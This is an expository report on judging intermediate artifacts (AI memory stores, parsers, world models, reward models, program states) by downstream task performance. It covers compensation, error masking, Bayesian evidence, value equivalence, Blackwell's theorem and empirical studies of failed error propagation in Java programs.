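# Judging an Intermediate Artifact by Downstream Task Performance

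## What does it mean to judge a part by the result of the whole?

Extrinsic evaluation means judging a component, or something a component produces, by how well a larger system performs with it. People who build software, language technology and machine-learning systems rely on it because much of what they make has no use on its own. A parse tree (a diagram of a sentence's grammar), for example, matters to most people only so far as it helps to produce a translation or a search result. The alternative, intrinsic evaluation, means examining the thing directly and comparing it with a specification or a known correct answer. The two methods can disagree because a system can succeed despite a bad part or fail despite a good one.

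### One question through a memory system

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, gives the example of a user called Barbara who mentions in conversation that she has become a Senior Researcher. The assistant is later asked, "What is Barbara's job title now?" It runs on a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *N-gram Language Models*). Large language models can answer questions and follow instructions by producing one word after another.

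The system goes through four stages between Barbara's remark and the reply. In the extraction stage, it picks out facts worth keeping from the conversation and writes each as a short text entry. In the updating stage, it changes or deletes older entries that the new ones have made obsolete, such as Barbara's previous title. When the question arrives, a retrieval stage searches the store for relevant entries, and the language model then writes an answer from the question and the retrieved entries. If *D* is the conversation, *E* is extraction and *U* is updating, the store is *M* = *U*(*E*(*D*)). If *q* is the question, *R* is retrieval and *A* is answering, the answer is *A*(*R*(*M*, *q*), *q*).

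The store *M* is an intermediate artifact, something a system produces or keeps for a later part to use. Retrieval and answering are its downstream components, or consumers. The end task is answering questions, usually scored by the share of answers that match a reference. An extrinsic evaluation judges the store by that score. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, the system replied "Lead Research Scientist", which counts as a failure. An intrinsic evaluation checks the store itself after Barbara's announcement to see whether the new title is there and the old one is gone.

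Chen and colleagues point out that a wrong answer does not show which stage caused the error. The extraction stage may have produced a false title, the updating stage may have left the old one in place, or the model may have given a false answer despite receiving the correct entry. A right answer does not show that every stage worked, either. Suppose the updating stage fails, leaving both titles in the store with their dates but without marking the older one as obsolete. Retrieval returns both, the model uses the one with the later date, and the reply, "Senior Researcher", is correct despite the error in the store.

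Compensation occurs when a downstream component reaches the right result even though the artifact is wrong or missing. *Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes test cases where this can happen, so a system that never updates its facts can still score well on them. A model may also guess, or rely on what it learned in training, when the memory store contains nothing useful. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models and found that 4 to 27 per cent of a model's correct answers lacked support in the memory entries it had received.

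An error in an intermediate state can also have no effect on the final output even when nothing compensates for it. Suppose the store has Barbara's title right but dates her promotion to May when it happened in June. A question about her title can still be answered correctly because the answer doesn't depend on the date. This is called error masking; software testers also call it failed error propagation.

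Compensation and masking both produce a false pass, in which the end task succeeds although the artifact is wrong. The opposite error, a false fail, can occur when the store has Barbara's title right but the search misses the entry because the question uses different words. The end task then fails, and a retrieval problem is mistaken for an error in the store.

The definition of a fault can easily hide false passes. *MemDoctor* (2026), a method for tracing memory failures to their source, treats a stage as faulty when its input contains a needed fact and its output does not. It looks for the earliest faulty stage, but records none when the final answer is right. This is reasonable for a repair tool, but if a store has lost Barbara's title and the model happens to guess it, the loss goes unrecorded.

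### Where the distinction comes from

Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) brought the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" into language technology in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, a University of Cambridge report. They drew on experience in document retrieval, where researchers had debated evaluation for decades. They defined intrinsic criteria as those concerning a system's own objective, and extrinsic criteria as those concerning its function, meaning "its role in relation to its setup's purpose". The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) illustrates the difference with a program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. The text's readability and accuracy are intrinsic criteria, while the extrinsic criterion is whether the crew make adequate decisions with it.

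In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, Karen Spärck Jones (1994) described a trade-off between testing a whole system and testing one component. She considered a test of the whole system the least problematic but also the least analytic, while a test of one component is the most analytic but also the most likely to impose standards that nobody using the system needs.

Parsers, programs that produce parse trees and similar structures, were an early test case. Mollá and Hutchinson (2003), in *Intrinsic versus Extrinsic Evaluations of Parsing Systems*, compared two of them, Conexor FDG and Link Grammar. They first scored each parser alone on 500 annotated sentences. Of the grammatical relations Conexor reported, 74.6 per cent were right, against 54.6 per cent for Link Grammar. Conexor also found more of the relations present in the sentences (59.7 against 43.7 per cent). They then put each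 parser inside a system that answers questions from Unix manual pages and ran 26 questions. On what they considered the fairest comparison, Conexor still led on a measure that combines accuracy with coverage, by 0.177 to 0.150. But it lost its large lead in accuracy, as 28.3 per cent of the answers returned with Conexor were relevant, against 31.8 per cent with Link Grammar.

Twenty-six questions are too few to make much of small differences, and the explanation is more useful than the numbers. In "John wanted Mary to come", neither the parse nor the relations read directly from it mark Mary as the subject of "come". The next component in the question-answering system worked this out by following several links in a row. This could be called compensation, but it could equally mean that the stand-alone test was too strict, since the information was in the parse for any component that looked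 for it. A disagreement between the stand-alone and downstream scores does not by itself show which was misleading.

### What a good end score might support

Suppose the assistant answers 95 of 100 questions about its users correctly. Somebody might conclude that the store works in this assistant, that the store is correct, or that it is good enough to use elsewhere, say in a payroll system. These are different claims, but people easily confuse them because the same score seems to support all three.

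A component can work well within a system and still be poor by other standards. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, give the example of some search engines that accept a query in one language and find documents in another. At the time, the engines' translation component did little better than replacing words one at a time. Yet these engines were about as effective as engines working in a single language, because several words in a document or query point to the same idea, and mistranslating one of them does little harm. The translation was good enough for search, but it was poor by human standards, and the search results would not have justified publishing it.

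The end score bears most directly on the claim that the artifact works here, but it doesn't show how much the artifact contributed. For example, the assistant may answer 95 questions with the store and 94 without it. Resnik and Lin measure a component's contribution by running the whole system with and without it, or with a rival in its place. Two versions of this experiment replace the artifact and rerun the end task. Placebo substitution uses a random or meaningless artifact of the same form, and oracle substitution uses one known to be correct.

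**One possible claim is that the artifact is correct.** How much a good answer should raise confidence in the store depends on how often a wrong store would also have led to a good answer. The claim also needs a standard of correctness, which is not always available. Whether Barbara holds the title is a matter of fact, but it is less clear what would make a list of an English word's senses correct. Belz (2009), in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, quotes the lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff's warning that a list of word senses independent of any task "is not a coherent concept". If two dictionaries divide a word differently, a program can be right by one and wrong by the other, and only a use for the program gives a reason to prefer either dictionary.

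Sometimes a part's correctness is well defined but not worth pursuing. In *Automatic language and information processing*, Spärck Jones (2001) imagines a spoken flight-enquiry system that recognises only part of a traveller's request. It asks a follow-up question that it might have needed to ask anyway, and after the same number of turns it has the same information as a system that recognised every word. Counting the errors in its transcript would penalise it for mistakes the traveller didn't notice. Those errors would matter if somebody reused the transcript, because the follow-up question supplied the missing information without correcting them.

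**A good result doesn't show that the artifact will work elsewhere.** The store with Barbara's two titles works as long as a capable model reads it. A program that copies the first matching title into a letter may use the old one. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) raises a similar concern about work done by agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reasoning, calling tools such as a search engine or a database, and observing the results until it decides the task is complete. Evaluators usually judge an agent by the state of the world after it finishes. In an example from the AI company Anthropic, they judge a flight-booking agent by whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent reports in its last message.

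Rosen and Rosen describe a system that writes a memo on expanding telehealth. Along the way, it produces digests of evidence, a set of criteria and an implementation plan. Then a new constraint requires the programme to be budget-neutral in its first year. Someone now has to change the criteria and rebuild the plan from them, so it matters whether the criteria were good and whether the system kept them. The first memo could have been acceptable even if the criteria were poor or had been discarded. Rosen and Rosen argue from a constructed case rather than an experiment, but they identify a real gap, since a score on the first memo does not test how well the work can be revised.

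Researchers have long disagreed about what evidence would support reuse. Spärck Jones held in 1994 that intrinsic tests have limited value for a general-purpose system, which needs extrinsic tests in many different settings. Belz agreed, and added that a specialised tool needs testing only in its own context. Walter (1998), in a review of *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, the book version of the Cambridge report, did not accept that a general system must be tied to a task before it can be evaluated. Walter thought evaluators could study such a system on its own and learn a good deal about its limits, and therefore about the kinds of task it would suit. Walter's position looks stronger for a store of facts than for a parser, because the truth of a job title does not vary with the reader. However, the store's selection of facts and the form they take still suit some readers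 better than others. Under either view, success in one assistant does not establish that the store will work in another.

### Why people prefer the end score

End-task scores are popular for good reasons. The first is that they measure what users want, while intrinsic measures have a record of diverging from that. Belz recalls a 1990s research project to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons. Talks about the project covered the brain's size, structure and power consumption, and the audience would ask whether anyone had done anything with it yet. Belz also cites an experiment by Law and colleagues (2005) in which doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but made better diagnoses from the descriptions. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, likewise notes that many common intrinsic scores may not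 correlate with extrinsic ones.

Scoring the end task also avoids the need to annotate correct outputs for the intermediate stages, which takes a lot of work. To test the stages of a memory system separately, Chen and colleagues needed about 15,000 annotated facts in addition to about 3,500 questions. Tao and colleagues had nine people check every conversation in their data. Toma and colleagues avoided annotation by starting from a known sequence of facts and having language models write documents around it, but human reviewers still had to correct the content of 11 per cent of them.

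Cost is the reason that has changed most. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) calls extrinsic tests the most meaningful kind but "expensive and difficult to run", and Poliak describes proper ones as often infeasible in a university laboratory. Both were referring to tests with human participants. Belz had already observed that the expense largely disappears when the output goes to another program, as it very often does with language models. In DyadMem, which has 61,210 questions, one model answers and another grades. It is now cheaper to test the final result than to inspect the intermediate artifact.

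Evaluations of agent memory usually judge the memory by the agent's answers. Toma and colleagues say that every existing evaluation does this, but Chen and colleagues had compared stored facts with known ones a year earlier. Toma and colleagues also cite a guide for practitioners in which Future AGI (2026) treats direct inspection of the store as bad practice.

People are even more inclined to judge an artifact by end scores when nobody knows what a correct one would look like. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions or answers and receives a numerical reward for each. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Often the reward comes from a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Developers use its scores to train the first model or to select the best of several outputs. The first model, called the policy, is the one users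 eventually interact with, so the end task is whatever they want it to do.

A reward model is therefore also an intermediate artifact, with the training process as its consumer. Barbara can confirm her job title, but there is no comparable fact about whether an essay deserves 0.7 or 0.8. Developers can check the scores against people's preferences between pairs of answers, or they can train a policy with the reward model and see whether the policy improves. An improvement may mean that the reward model was accurate, or it may have had little to do with the scores.

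## When does success at the end show that the part was right?

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a success should raise confidence in an artifact. Let *p* be the probability, before any test, that the artifact is right. Let *s*₁ be the probability that the end task succeeds when the artifact is right, and *s*₀ the probability that it succeeds when the artifact is wrong. We can call *s*₀ the compensation rate, although it also counts successes that come from error masking.

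The probability that the artifact is right and the task succeeds is *p* × *s*₁. The probability that the artifact is wrong and the task succeeds anyway is (1 − *p*) × *s*₀. After a success, the odds that the artifact is right are the ratio of the two:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *s*₁ / *s*₀

The part before the multiplication sign is the odds before the test, so a success multiplies the odds by *s*₁/*s*₀.

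Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that an assistant's memory store is right, and that the assistant answers correctly 95 per cent of the time when it is. If the assistant still answers correctly 60 per cent of the time with a wrong store, one correct answer raises the probability that the store is right from 70 to 79 per cent. Ten independent correct answers raise it to over 99 per cent. If the assistant answers correctly 90 per cent of the time with a wrong store, one correct answer raises the probability only to 71 per cent, and ten raise it to 80 per cent.

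A failure multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*₁)/(1 − *s*₀). When the compensation rate *s*₀ is 0.6, this factor is an eighth, and it takes five successes to offset one failure. When the rate is 0.9, the factor is a half, and it takes 13. At that rate, a score of 95 out of 100 multiplies the odds by only about 5. Without knowing *s*₀, a reader can't tell whether a score is strong or weak evidence, and measuring *s*₀ requires running the system with artifacts known to be wrong.

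### Why ten successes may count as one

The figure of 99 is correct only if the successes are independent, given whether the store is right. They rarely are, because the same search and language model handle every question and tend to treat the same fault the same way. For example, a model that chooses between Barbara's two titles by picking the one with the later date will probably do so every time.

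Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model can get around the faults in 63 per cent of wrong stores, and succeeds as often with those as with a right store, while the other 37 per cent always lead to failure. The average compensation rate is still 0.6, and the first success still raises the probability that the store is right to 0.79. But that success also rules out every store that always leads to failure. Later successes are just as likely with the remaining wrong stores as with a right one, so the probability stays at 0.79 however many more follow.

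Something similar happens in MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games at a very high level. MuZero plans with a learned world model, which predicts what will follow from each action. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on three simple games and compared the world model's predicted rewards with the actual rewards. The predictions were less accurate for policies (rules for choosing actions) that differed more from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero still played well, partly because a separate network steers its search towards moves for which the model is more accurate. This happens at every move, so a long run of good games largely repeats the same compensation for the model's errors.

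Even independent tests can all miss the same fault. If a random test run exposes a fault with probability *r*, then *N* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. Aguilar Martín (2026) studied this in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, using world models that language models write as code. In one example, a cart moves along a track with a wall that it can't pass. With the wall at its furthest position, a run of random actions hits the wall with probability 0.0024. A hundred runs would all miss it about 79 per cent of the time, so passing all hundred multiplies the odds that the model is right about the wall by only 1.27.

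A model that omits the wall passes such a test but does badly in use. The planner, a program that looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, drives right in every episode and gets stuck, losing nearly all the reward it could have earned. The wall was missing from the model because the data never showed it. When the sample included contact with the wall or its equivalent in a second task, GPT-5.x wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Aguilar Martín also worked out where the test was provably informative, and only about 2 per cent of the stuck planner's queries fell there. The planner repeatedly queried the model about places that random actions seldom reach.

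### A result depends on the whole system

Both *s*₁ and *s*₀ depend on more than the artifact. For a memory store, they also depend on the search, the language model, the questions and the grading method. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued more generally that a scientific hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the result alone doesn't show which. A successful prediction supports them jointly, but some of them may still be false.

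The odds rule shows how other components can make a result less informative. If the compensation rate is again 0.6, but the search now breaks down on 30 per cent of questions, always causing a failure, then *s*₁ falls from 0.95 to 0.665 and *s*₀ from 0.6 to 0.42. Their ratio is unchanged, so a success is as good evidence as before. But because the search often causes the failure, a failure now cuts the odds only to 58 per cent of what they were, rather than to 12.5 per cent.

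Suppose instead that the search works, but the model can answer half of the questions from what it learned in training. This raises *s*₁ to 0.975 and *s*₀ to 0.8. A failure still cuts the odds that the part was right to an eighth of what they were, but a success multiplies them by 1.22 instead of 1.58. A capable downstream component therefore makes successes hard to interpret, just as an unreliable one does for failures. This is likely to become the bigger problem as language models improve.

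Researchers can still assign credit or blame. They can test the search separately to estimate how often it fails, and they can replace one component while keeping the others fixed, which changes only one assumption at a time. The Duhem-Quine point is a reason to run such tests, since the end score cannot substitute for them.

### The other artifacts that would have passed

If an artifact passes every test, it belongs to the set of artifacts with which this consumer succeeds on these inputs. With *C* for the consumer, *X* for the inputs and *a* for an artifact, the set is

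{*a* : *C*(*a*, *x*) is correct for every *x* in *X*}

Adding test inputs can only remove artifacts from the set that produces a perfect score. A consumer that is better at compensating for errors usually enlarges this set, because more wrong artifacts pass. A perfect score is therefore stronger evidence that an artifact is correct when the set is smaller.

For world models, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a set contains. Many planning methods rely on a calculation called the Bellman update. It starts from a function *v* that assigns a number to every state of the world, usually an estimate of future reward. For a policy π and a state *s*, the update gives

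(*T*_π *v*)(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ *v*(*S*′)]

Here *A* is the action that the policy picks, *r* is the immediate reward and *S*′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible actions and next states. Two world models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will do the same thing with either model, even if one is inaccurate.

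*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze where the only reward is at the goal. The best achievable value of a square is γ^*d*, where γ is the discount factor and *d* is the shortest distance to the goal, so two squares equally far from the goal have the same value. A model can predict that a step leads to one of them when it leads to the other, and the planner will still choose the right moves. If the goal were elsewhere in the maze, the two squares might be at different distances from it, and the same mistake could send the planner the wrong way.

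Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of value-equivalent models until only a perfect model is left. They also derive an upper limit on the set's size. In a world with ten states and four actions, a table of transition probabilities contains 360 numbers that can vary freely. If a model must be value equivalent for four policies that together cover every action, five independent functions leave at most 200 of those numbers free, and ten leave none. However, a function that is a weighted sum of functions already included excludes no further models. Similarly, a hundred questions that all depend on the same entry in a memory store may exclude no more wrong stores than one question does.

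Letcher and colleagues found that the number of tests needed also depends on the world. They tried to reconstruct the world from an agent's estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring. In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough in theory, provided that its rewards give different states different values (the maze's single reward doesn't). In a world with chance, there generally have to be as many goals as states, though fewer can be enough in practice. In versions of a four-room grid, almost perfect reconstruction took one goal without chance, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. But these reconstructions used detailed numerical estimates for every action, which contain far more information than a record of passes and fails.

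Long tasks can also narrow the possibilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can achieve many different goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. They proved that one can reconstruct the probability *P* of any transition from such an agent's choices, with an error no greater than

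√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.25 when the goals have ten steps and 0.075 when they have a hundred. If the agent only pursues goals it must reach in the next step, even perfect performance puts no useful limit on the error. An agent can also do well on long goals while being badly wrong about rare transitions, which fits what happened with the wall.

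The theorem shows that the information must be somewhere in the agent, but not that it is in a particular artifact, because the consumer may hold it instead. In experiments by He and colleagues, planning improved MuZero's play substantially, but they noted that some of the improvement could have come from its value network, which estimates future reward directly, rather than from the world model.

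Artifacts trained on an end score need particular caution, because they may learn only what the score requires. Vakalis (2026, *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*) trained world models on images that depended on four hidden quantities and also contained a large distraction. When the training target was a single number based on those quantities, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal state explained 10 per cent of their variation. When the target covered all four, the readout explained 76.5 per cent. The model represented as many of the quantities as the target had independent components, from one to four. But a single reward was enough when the model also had to reconstruct images in which the quantities were plainly visible. A low-information score is therefore less of a worry when another part of training requires the missing information.

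### Whether one artifact can be better for every task

The set of passing artifacts depends on the consumer and the inputs, so the ranking of two artifacts may too. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell states when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision. Blackwell proved it for two possible states of the world in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and left the general case open. He gave a proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

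Blackwell's theorem says that source *P* is at least as good as source *Q* for every decision problem if and only if *Q* is a garbling of *P*. This means that someone who sees only *P*'s signal could produce *Q*'s signal from it, perhaps by adding random noise. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes each source as a table with a row for each state, giving the probabilities of the possible signals. *Q* is a garbling of *P* if *Q* = *PM*, where *M* is a table of probabilities that does not depend on the state.

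If *Q* is a garbling of *P*, having *P* can't leave somebody worse off than having *Q*. As Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, they can garble *P* themselves and then decide exactly as they would have with *Q*. The converse is harder to prove, but it is the one that matters for testing. If *Q* is not a garbling of *P*, *Q* does better than *P* on some task.

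Suppose there are three equally likely states, 1, 2 and 3. Source A reveals whether the state is 1, and source B reveals whether it is 3. If the task is to say whether the state is 1, a person using source A is right every time. A person using source B knows the answer when the state is 3 but otherwise has to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so they are right two-thirds of the time. If the task is to say whether the state is 3, these success rates swap. Each source is better than the other on one of the tasks, so neither can be a garbling of the other.

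Neither source gives false information in this example. But on the question of whether the state is 1, answers based on source B are right two-thirds of the time, which is no better than always answering "no" without a source. An evaluator who used only that task would conclude that B was useless, and one who used only the other task would conclude the same about A.

Measuring how much information each source carries doesn't solve the problem, because the more informative source can be worth less to the decision maker. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, the source that leaves less uncertainty about the state has an expected payoff of 3/8, while the other has 1/2. The extra information is mostly about a state in which no action brings any payoff.

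*Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that Blackwell's condition is demanding and leaves many pairs of sources unranked. One way to rank more of them is to consider fewer tasks. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an older ordering by Lehmann that covers only decisions in which higher actions are more valuable in higher states, such as giving a larger dose for a more severe illness. A developer who knows in advance which kinds of task an artifact will serve can likewise compare artifacts on those tasks alone. Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the decision maker makes the best possible use of each source. Real consumers often don't, so an artifact with more information can still produce a lower score.

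### When usefulness is enough

These results also support the pragmatic view that an artifact with one fixed consumer only needs to be useful to that consumer. Grimm and colleagues argue that two models should count as different only if they differ on the policies and functions people will actually apply them to. If two models lead to the same decisions, developers may as well choose the one that is smaller or easier to learn.

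Training a model for general accuracy can even make the result worse. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. They limited the size of the models and used each to find a policy for simple tasks, such as catching a falling object or balancing a pole on a cart. The models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when the size limits were tight. A small model can't represent everything, and general training uses some of its capacity on details that don't affect the decisions.

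Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of world models for robots in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* They say that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that a model of limited size can't be globally accurate. They think a model's accuracy can only be defined relative to a stated set of policies, values and outcomes. They also criticize recent papers for often claiming more than their tests support, for example by using realistic video as evidence that a model will help a robot make decisions.

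The pragmatic position is convincing as long as the consumer and its inputs stay the same. A developer who cares only about how well one assistant answers one kind of question has little reason to repair a store whose faults never affect the answers. But the consumer or its inputs can change without anyone intending it. MuZero's policy changes as it learns, so planning can lead to actions for which its world model is inaccurate. The cart's planner and the random actions in the acceptance test used the same model of the same track, but they were different consumers.

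An artifact may also be more accurate than its tests required. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to target positions, using only four goals, and then extracted the world model implicit in its estimates. They trained policies entirely inside that model, and these came close to the best possible performance at reaching particular speeds, although the agent had never had a goal involving speed. Narrow training therefore does not always give narrow knowledge. However, Letcher and colleagues knew the model was good because they tested it on the new goals. The agent's success at reaching positions would not have shown this.

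The pragmatic position and the stricter one therefore disagree mostly about how many uses an artifact will have. For a single use, a wrong artifact can be as good as a right one. As the number of uses grows, fewer wrong artifacts can serve them all, and Grimm and colleagues showed that only a perfect world model can serve every possible use.

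## How often do faults in a program vanish before the output?

Software testers have measured compensation rates for decades. They take a program with a known fault (a mistake in its code), run it on many inputs, and compare the results with those of the correct version. The program's state, which is the set of values it holds in memory at a given moment, is an intermediate artifact, and the code that runs afterwards is its consumer.

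### Three conditions for a visible failure

In the early 1990s the software engineer Jeffrey Voas described three conditions for a fault to cause a visible failure. The program must execute the faulty code, the execution must corrupt the program's state, and the corruption must reach the output. Testers call this the PIE model, after propagation, infection and execution.

Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) give an example in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*. A program should add 2 to a number *x*, but it multiplies *x* by 3 instead. If the result is positive, the next step replaces it with its remainder after division by 4. For the input 4, the faulty program gets 12 and the correct one gets 6. Their remainders are 0 and 2, so the faulty program's output is wrong. For the input 5, the two programs get 15 and 7, which both leave a remainder of 3, so the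 faulty program's output is right.

For the input 1, both programs compute 3, so the faulty code runs without corrupting anything. In general, the two results differ by 2(*x* − 1), which is a multiple of 4 whenever *x* is odd. The output is therefore right for every odd positive input and wrong for every even one. A tester who tried only odd positive inputs would never see a failure.

Testers call a program coincidentally correct when it executes a fault and still produces the right output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a weak form, in which the fault does not corrupt the state (as with input 1), from a strong form, in which the fault corrupts the state but the test still passes (as with input 5). This report calls the strong form error masking.

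The chance that a random input exposes a fault is the product of three probabilities:

P(execution) × P(corruption, given execution) × P(reaching the output, given corruption)

If half of all inputs reach the faulty code, 40 per cent of those corrupt the state, and 10 per cent of the corrupted states affect the output, then 2 per cent of inputs cause a failure. Voas and colleagues proposed estimating all three probabilities for each place in a program. Testers could run the program to see how often it reaches that place, simulate faults to see how often they corrupt the state, and alter values directly to see how often the output changes.

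Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt later added a fourth condition to their version of the model, that the test must check the part of the result that is wrong. A test that checks only the total on an invoice will pass even if the customer's name is wrong.

### How code destroys information

The remainder operation can hide an error because it turns many different values into the same one. Clark and Hierons (2011), in *Squeeziness*, call this a collision. An error is masked when the correct and corrupted states collide. Clark and Hierons proposed measuring how prone a piece of code is to collisions by how much information it destroys.

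Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If a variable *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

The Squeeziness of a function *f* is the entropy of its input *I* minus the entropy of its output *O*:

Sq(*f*) = *H*(*I*) − *H*(*O*)

Suppose *x* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15. Its entropy is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The remainder *x* % 4 is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so its entropy is 2 bits. The operation's Squeeziness is the entropy lost, 4 − 2 = 2 bits. Adding 2 to *x* has a Squeeziness of zero, because different inputs always give different results.

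Each of the 16 numbers shares its remainder with three of the other 15, so two different numbers picked at random collide with probability 0.2. The errors in the example vanish more often than that because they are always even and half of them are multiples of 4. Squeeziness describes the code that follows a fault, but how often errors vanish also depends on the kind of errors the fault produces.

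An older measure divides the number of possible inputs by the number of possible outputs. Clark and Hierons show that this ignores how evenly the inputs are spread across the outputs. They compare two functions that each turn six inputs into two outputs. One sends three inputs to each output, and the other sends five to one output and one to the other. The older measure is 3 for both, but the uneven function loses more information (1.94 bits against 1.58), and two random inputs are more likely to produce the same output (0.67 against 0.4).

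Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, tested related measures on 30 programs with 7.14 million test cases. On average, one test in ten masked an error. Two of their five measures had a rank correlation close to 0.95 with the actual rate of masking (1 would mean identical orders). A talk abstract by Clark on the same work, which counts 20 programs rather than 30, gives a correlation of 0.956 for a measure based on the path a program takes after the error, but only 0.699 for a measure attached to a statement. This makes sense, because the same statement can lead to code that preserves an error on one path and to code that erases it on another.

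The researchers in these experiments had full information about entropy and masking, which testers of ordinary software lack. Androutsopoulos and colleagues suggested easily computed estimates as a longer-term possibility, and Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) still described them as a potential way to decide how much testing a program needs.

Information loss also builds up as an error passes through more operations. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, studied programs produced by random variation and selection, which were deeply nested formulas where each operation passes its result up to the next. Langdon replaced an intermediate value with a random one 9.7 million times, and 99.7 per cent of the outputs did not change. The effect of a change fell exponentially with depth, at a rate between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5), so 10 levels of nesting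 reduce it to between 4 and 14 per cent. Few people write programs like this, so the 99.7 per cent is weak evidence about ordinary software, but the experiment shows that a long chain of operations can stop nearly all errors from reaching the output.

### What happens with real faults

Many masking experiments use seeded faults, which are small changes that a tool makes to working code, such as replacing ">" with "≥". Tools can produce thousands of these faults, but they may not behave like programmers' own mistakes.

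Jahangirova and colleagues used Defects4J, which contains real bugs from six Java projects and the developers' fix for each. They took 386 bugs and first tested the faulty methods (named blocks of code that do one job) on their own. They aimed for 1,000 runs per bug, and in each run they compared the variables of the faulty and fixed versions at matching points. In 258,372 runs, they never saw an error appear and then vanish before the method ended. The fault had an effect outside the method in 139,010 runs, and in the others it never corrupted the state.

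They then seeded 1,125 faults in methods from the same projects, and errors vanished in 3.7 per cent of 889,375 runs. Real bugs seem to differ because there is often little code between the mistake and the method's result. In 35 per cent of the methods, the developers' fix either changed the statement that returns the result or added a condition for returning or stopping early. In another case, a statistical function multiplied by a weight instead of dividing by it, then added the wrong number directly to the sum it returned.

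Next, they tested a whole system, the Closure Compiler, which rewrites JavaScript programs to make them smaller. They ran versions with 132 different bugs on 5,070 JavaScript files and compared the output with that of the fixed versions. The files triggered only 22 of the bugs, in 528 runs. The output was wrong in 424 of those runs, and an error vanished before reaching the output in 60, or 11.4 per cent. In 52 of the 60, the error was still present when the faulty method finished, and later code removed it.

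The 11.4 per cent figure depends heavily on one bug. Only four bugs had any masked errors, and one of them accounts for 41 of the 60 runs. Without that bug, the rate would be 5.8 per cent.

Abou Assi and colleagues studied the same collection but used the developers' own tests. For each of 395 bugs, they and their students wrote two checks by hand next to the faulty code. One recorded whether the program had reached the fault, and the other recorded whether the state was wrong. They found 35,466 tests that passed despite a corrupted state and 930 that failed, a ratio of 38.1 to 1. Another 56,274 tests reached the fault without corrupting the state.

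They also ranked the tests by how many methods each one ran and found more masking per failure in tests that ran more methods, but they call the trend "not very strong". The Closure Compiler's tests run 734 methods on average, far more than those of the other projects, and for each test that failed, 89 masked an error. Masked errors had usually passed through more code than errors that caused failures, including more conditions and remainder operations. This difference was clear in four of the projects and weak in the other two.

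### Why the figures are so far apart

One study of Defects4J found no masking in single methods, while another found 38 masked errors for every failure. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and what they compared it with. In the table below, the runs come from Jahangirova and colleagues, and the developers' tests come from Abou Assi and colleagues. The figures of 12.4 and 97.4 per cent are calculated from their counts.

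| Result | Cases where an error vanished | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 runs of single methods | 258,372 runs that executed a real fault |
| 3.7% | 33,362 runs of single methods | 889,375 runs that executed a seeded fault |
| 11.4% | 60 runs of a whole compiler | 528 runs that executed a real fault |
| 12.4% | 60 runs of a whole compiler | 484 runs in which a real fault corrupted the state |
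| 2.3% | 35,466 developers' tests | about 1.53 million tests of faulty programs |
| 30% | 35,466 developers' tests | about 120,000 tests that entered the faulty method |
| 38.1 times | 35,466 developers' tests | 930 tests that failed |
| 97.4% | 35,466 developers' tests | 36,396 tests in which a real fault corrupted the state |

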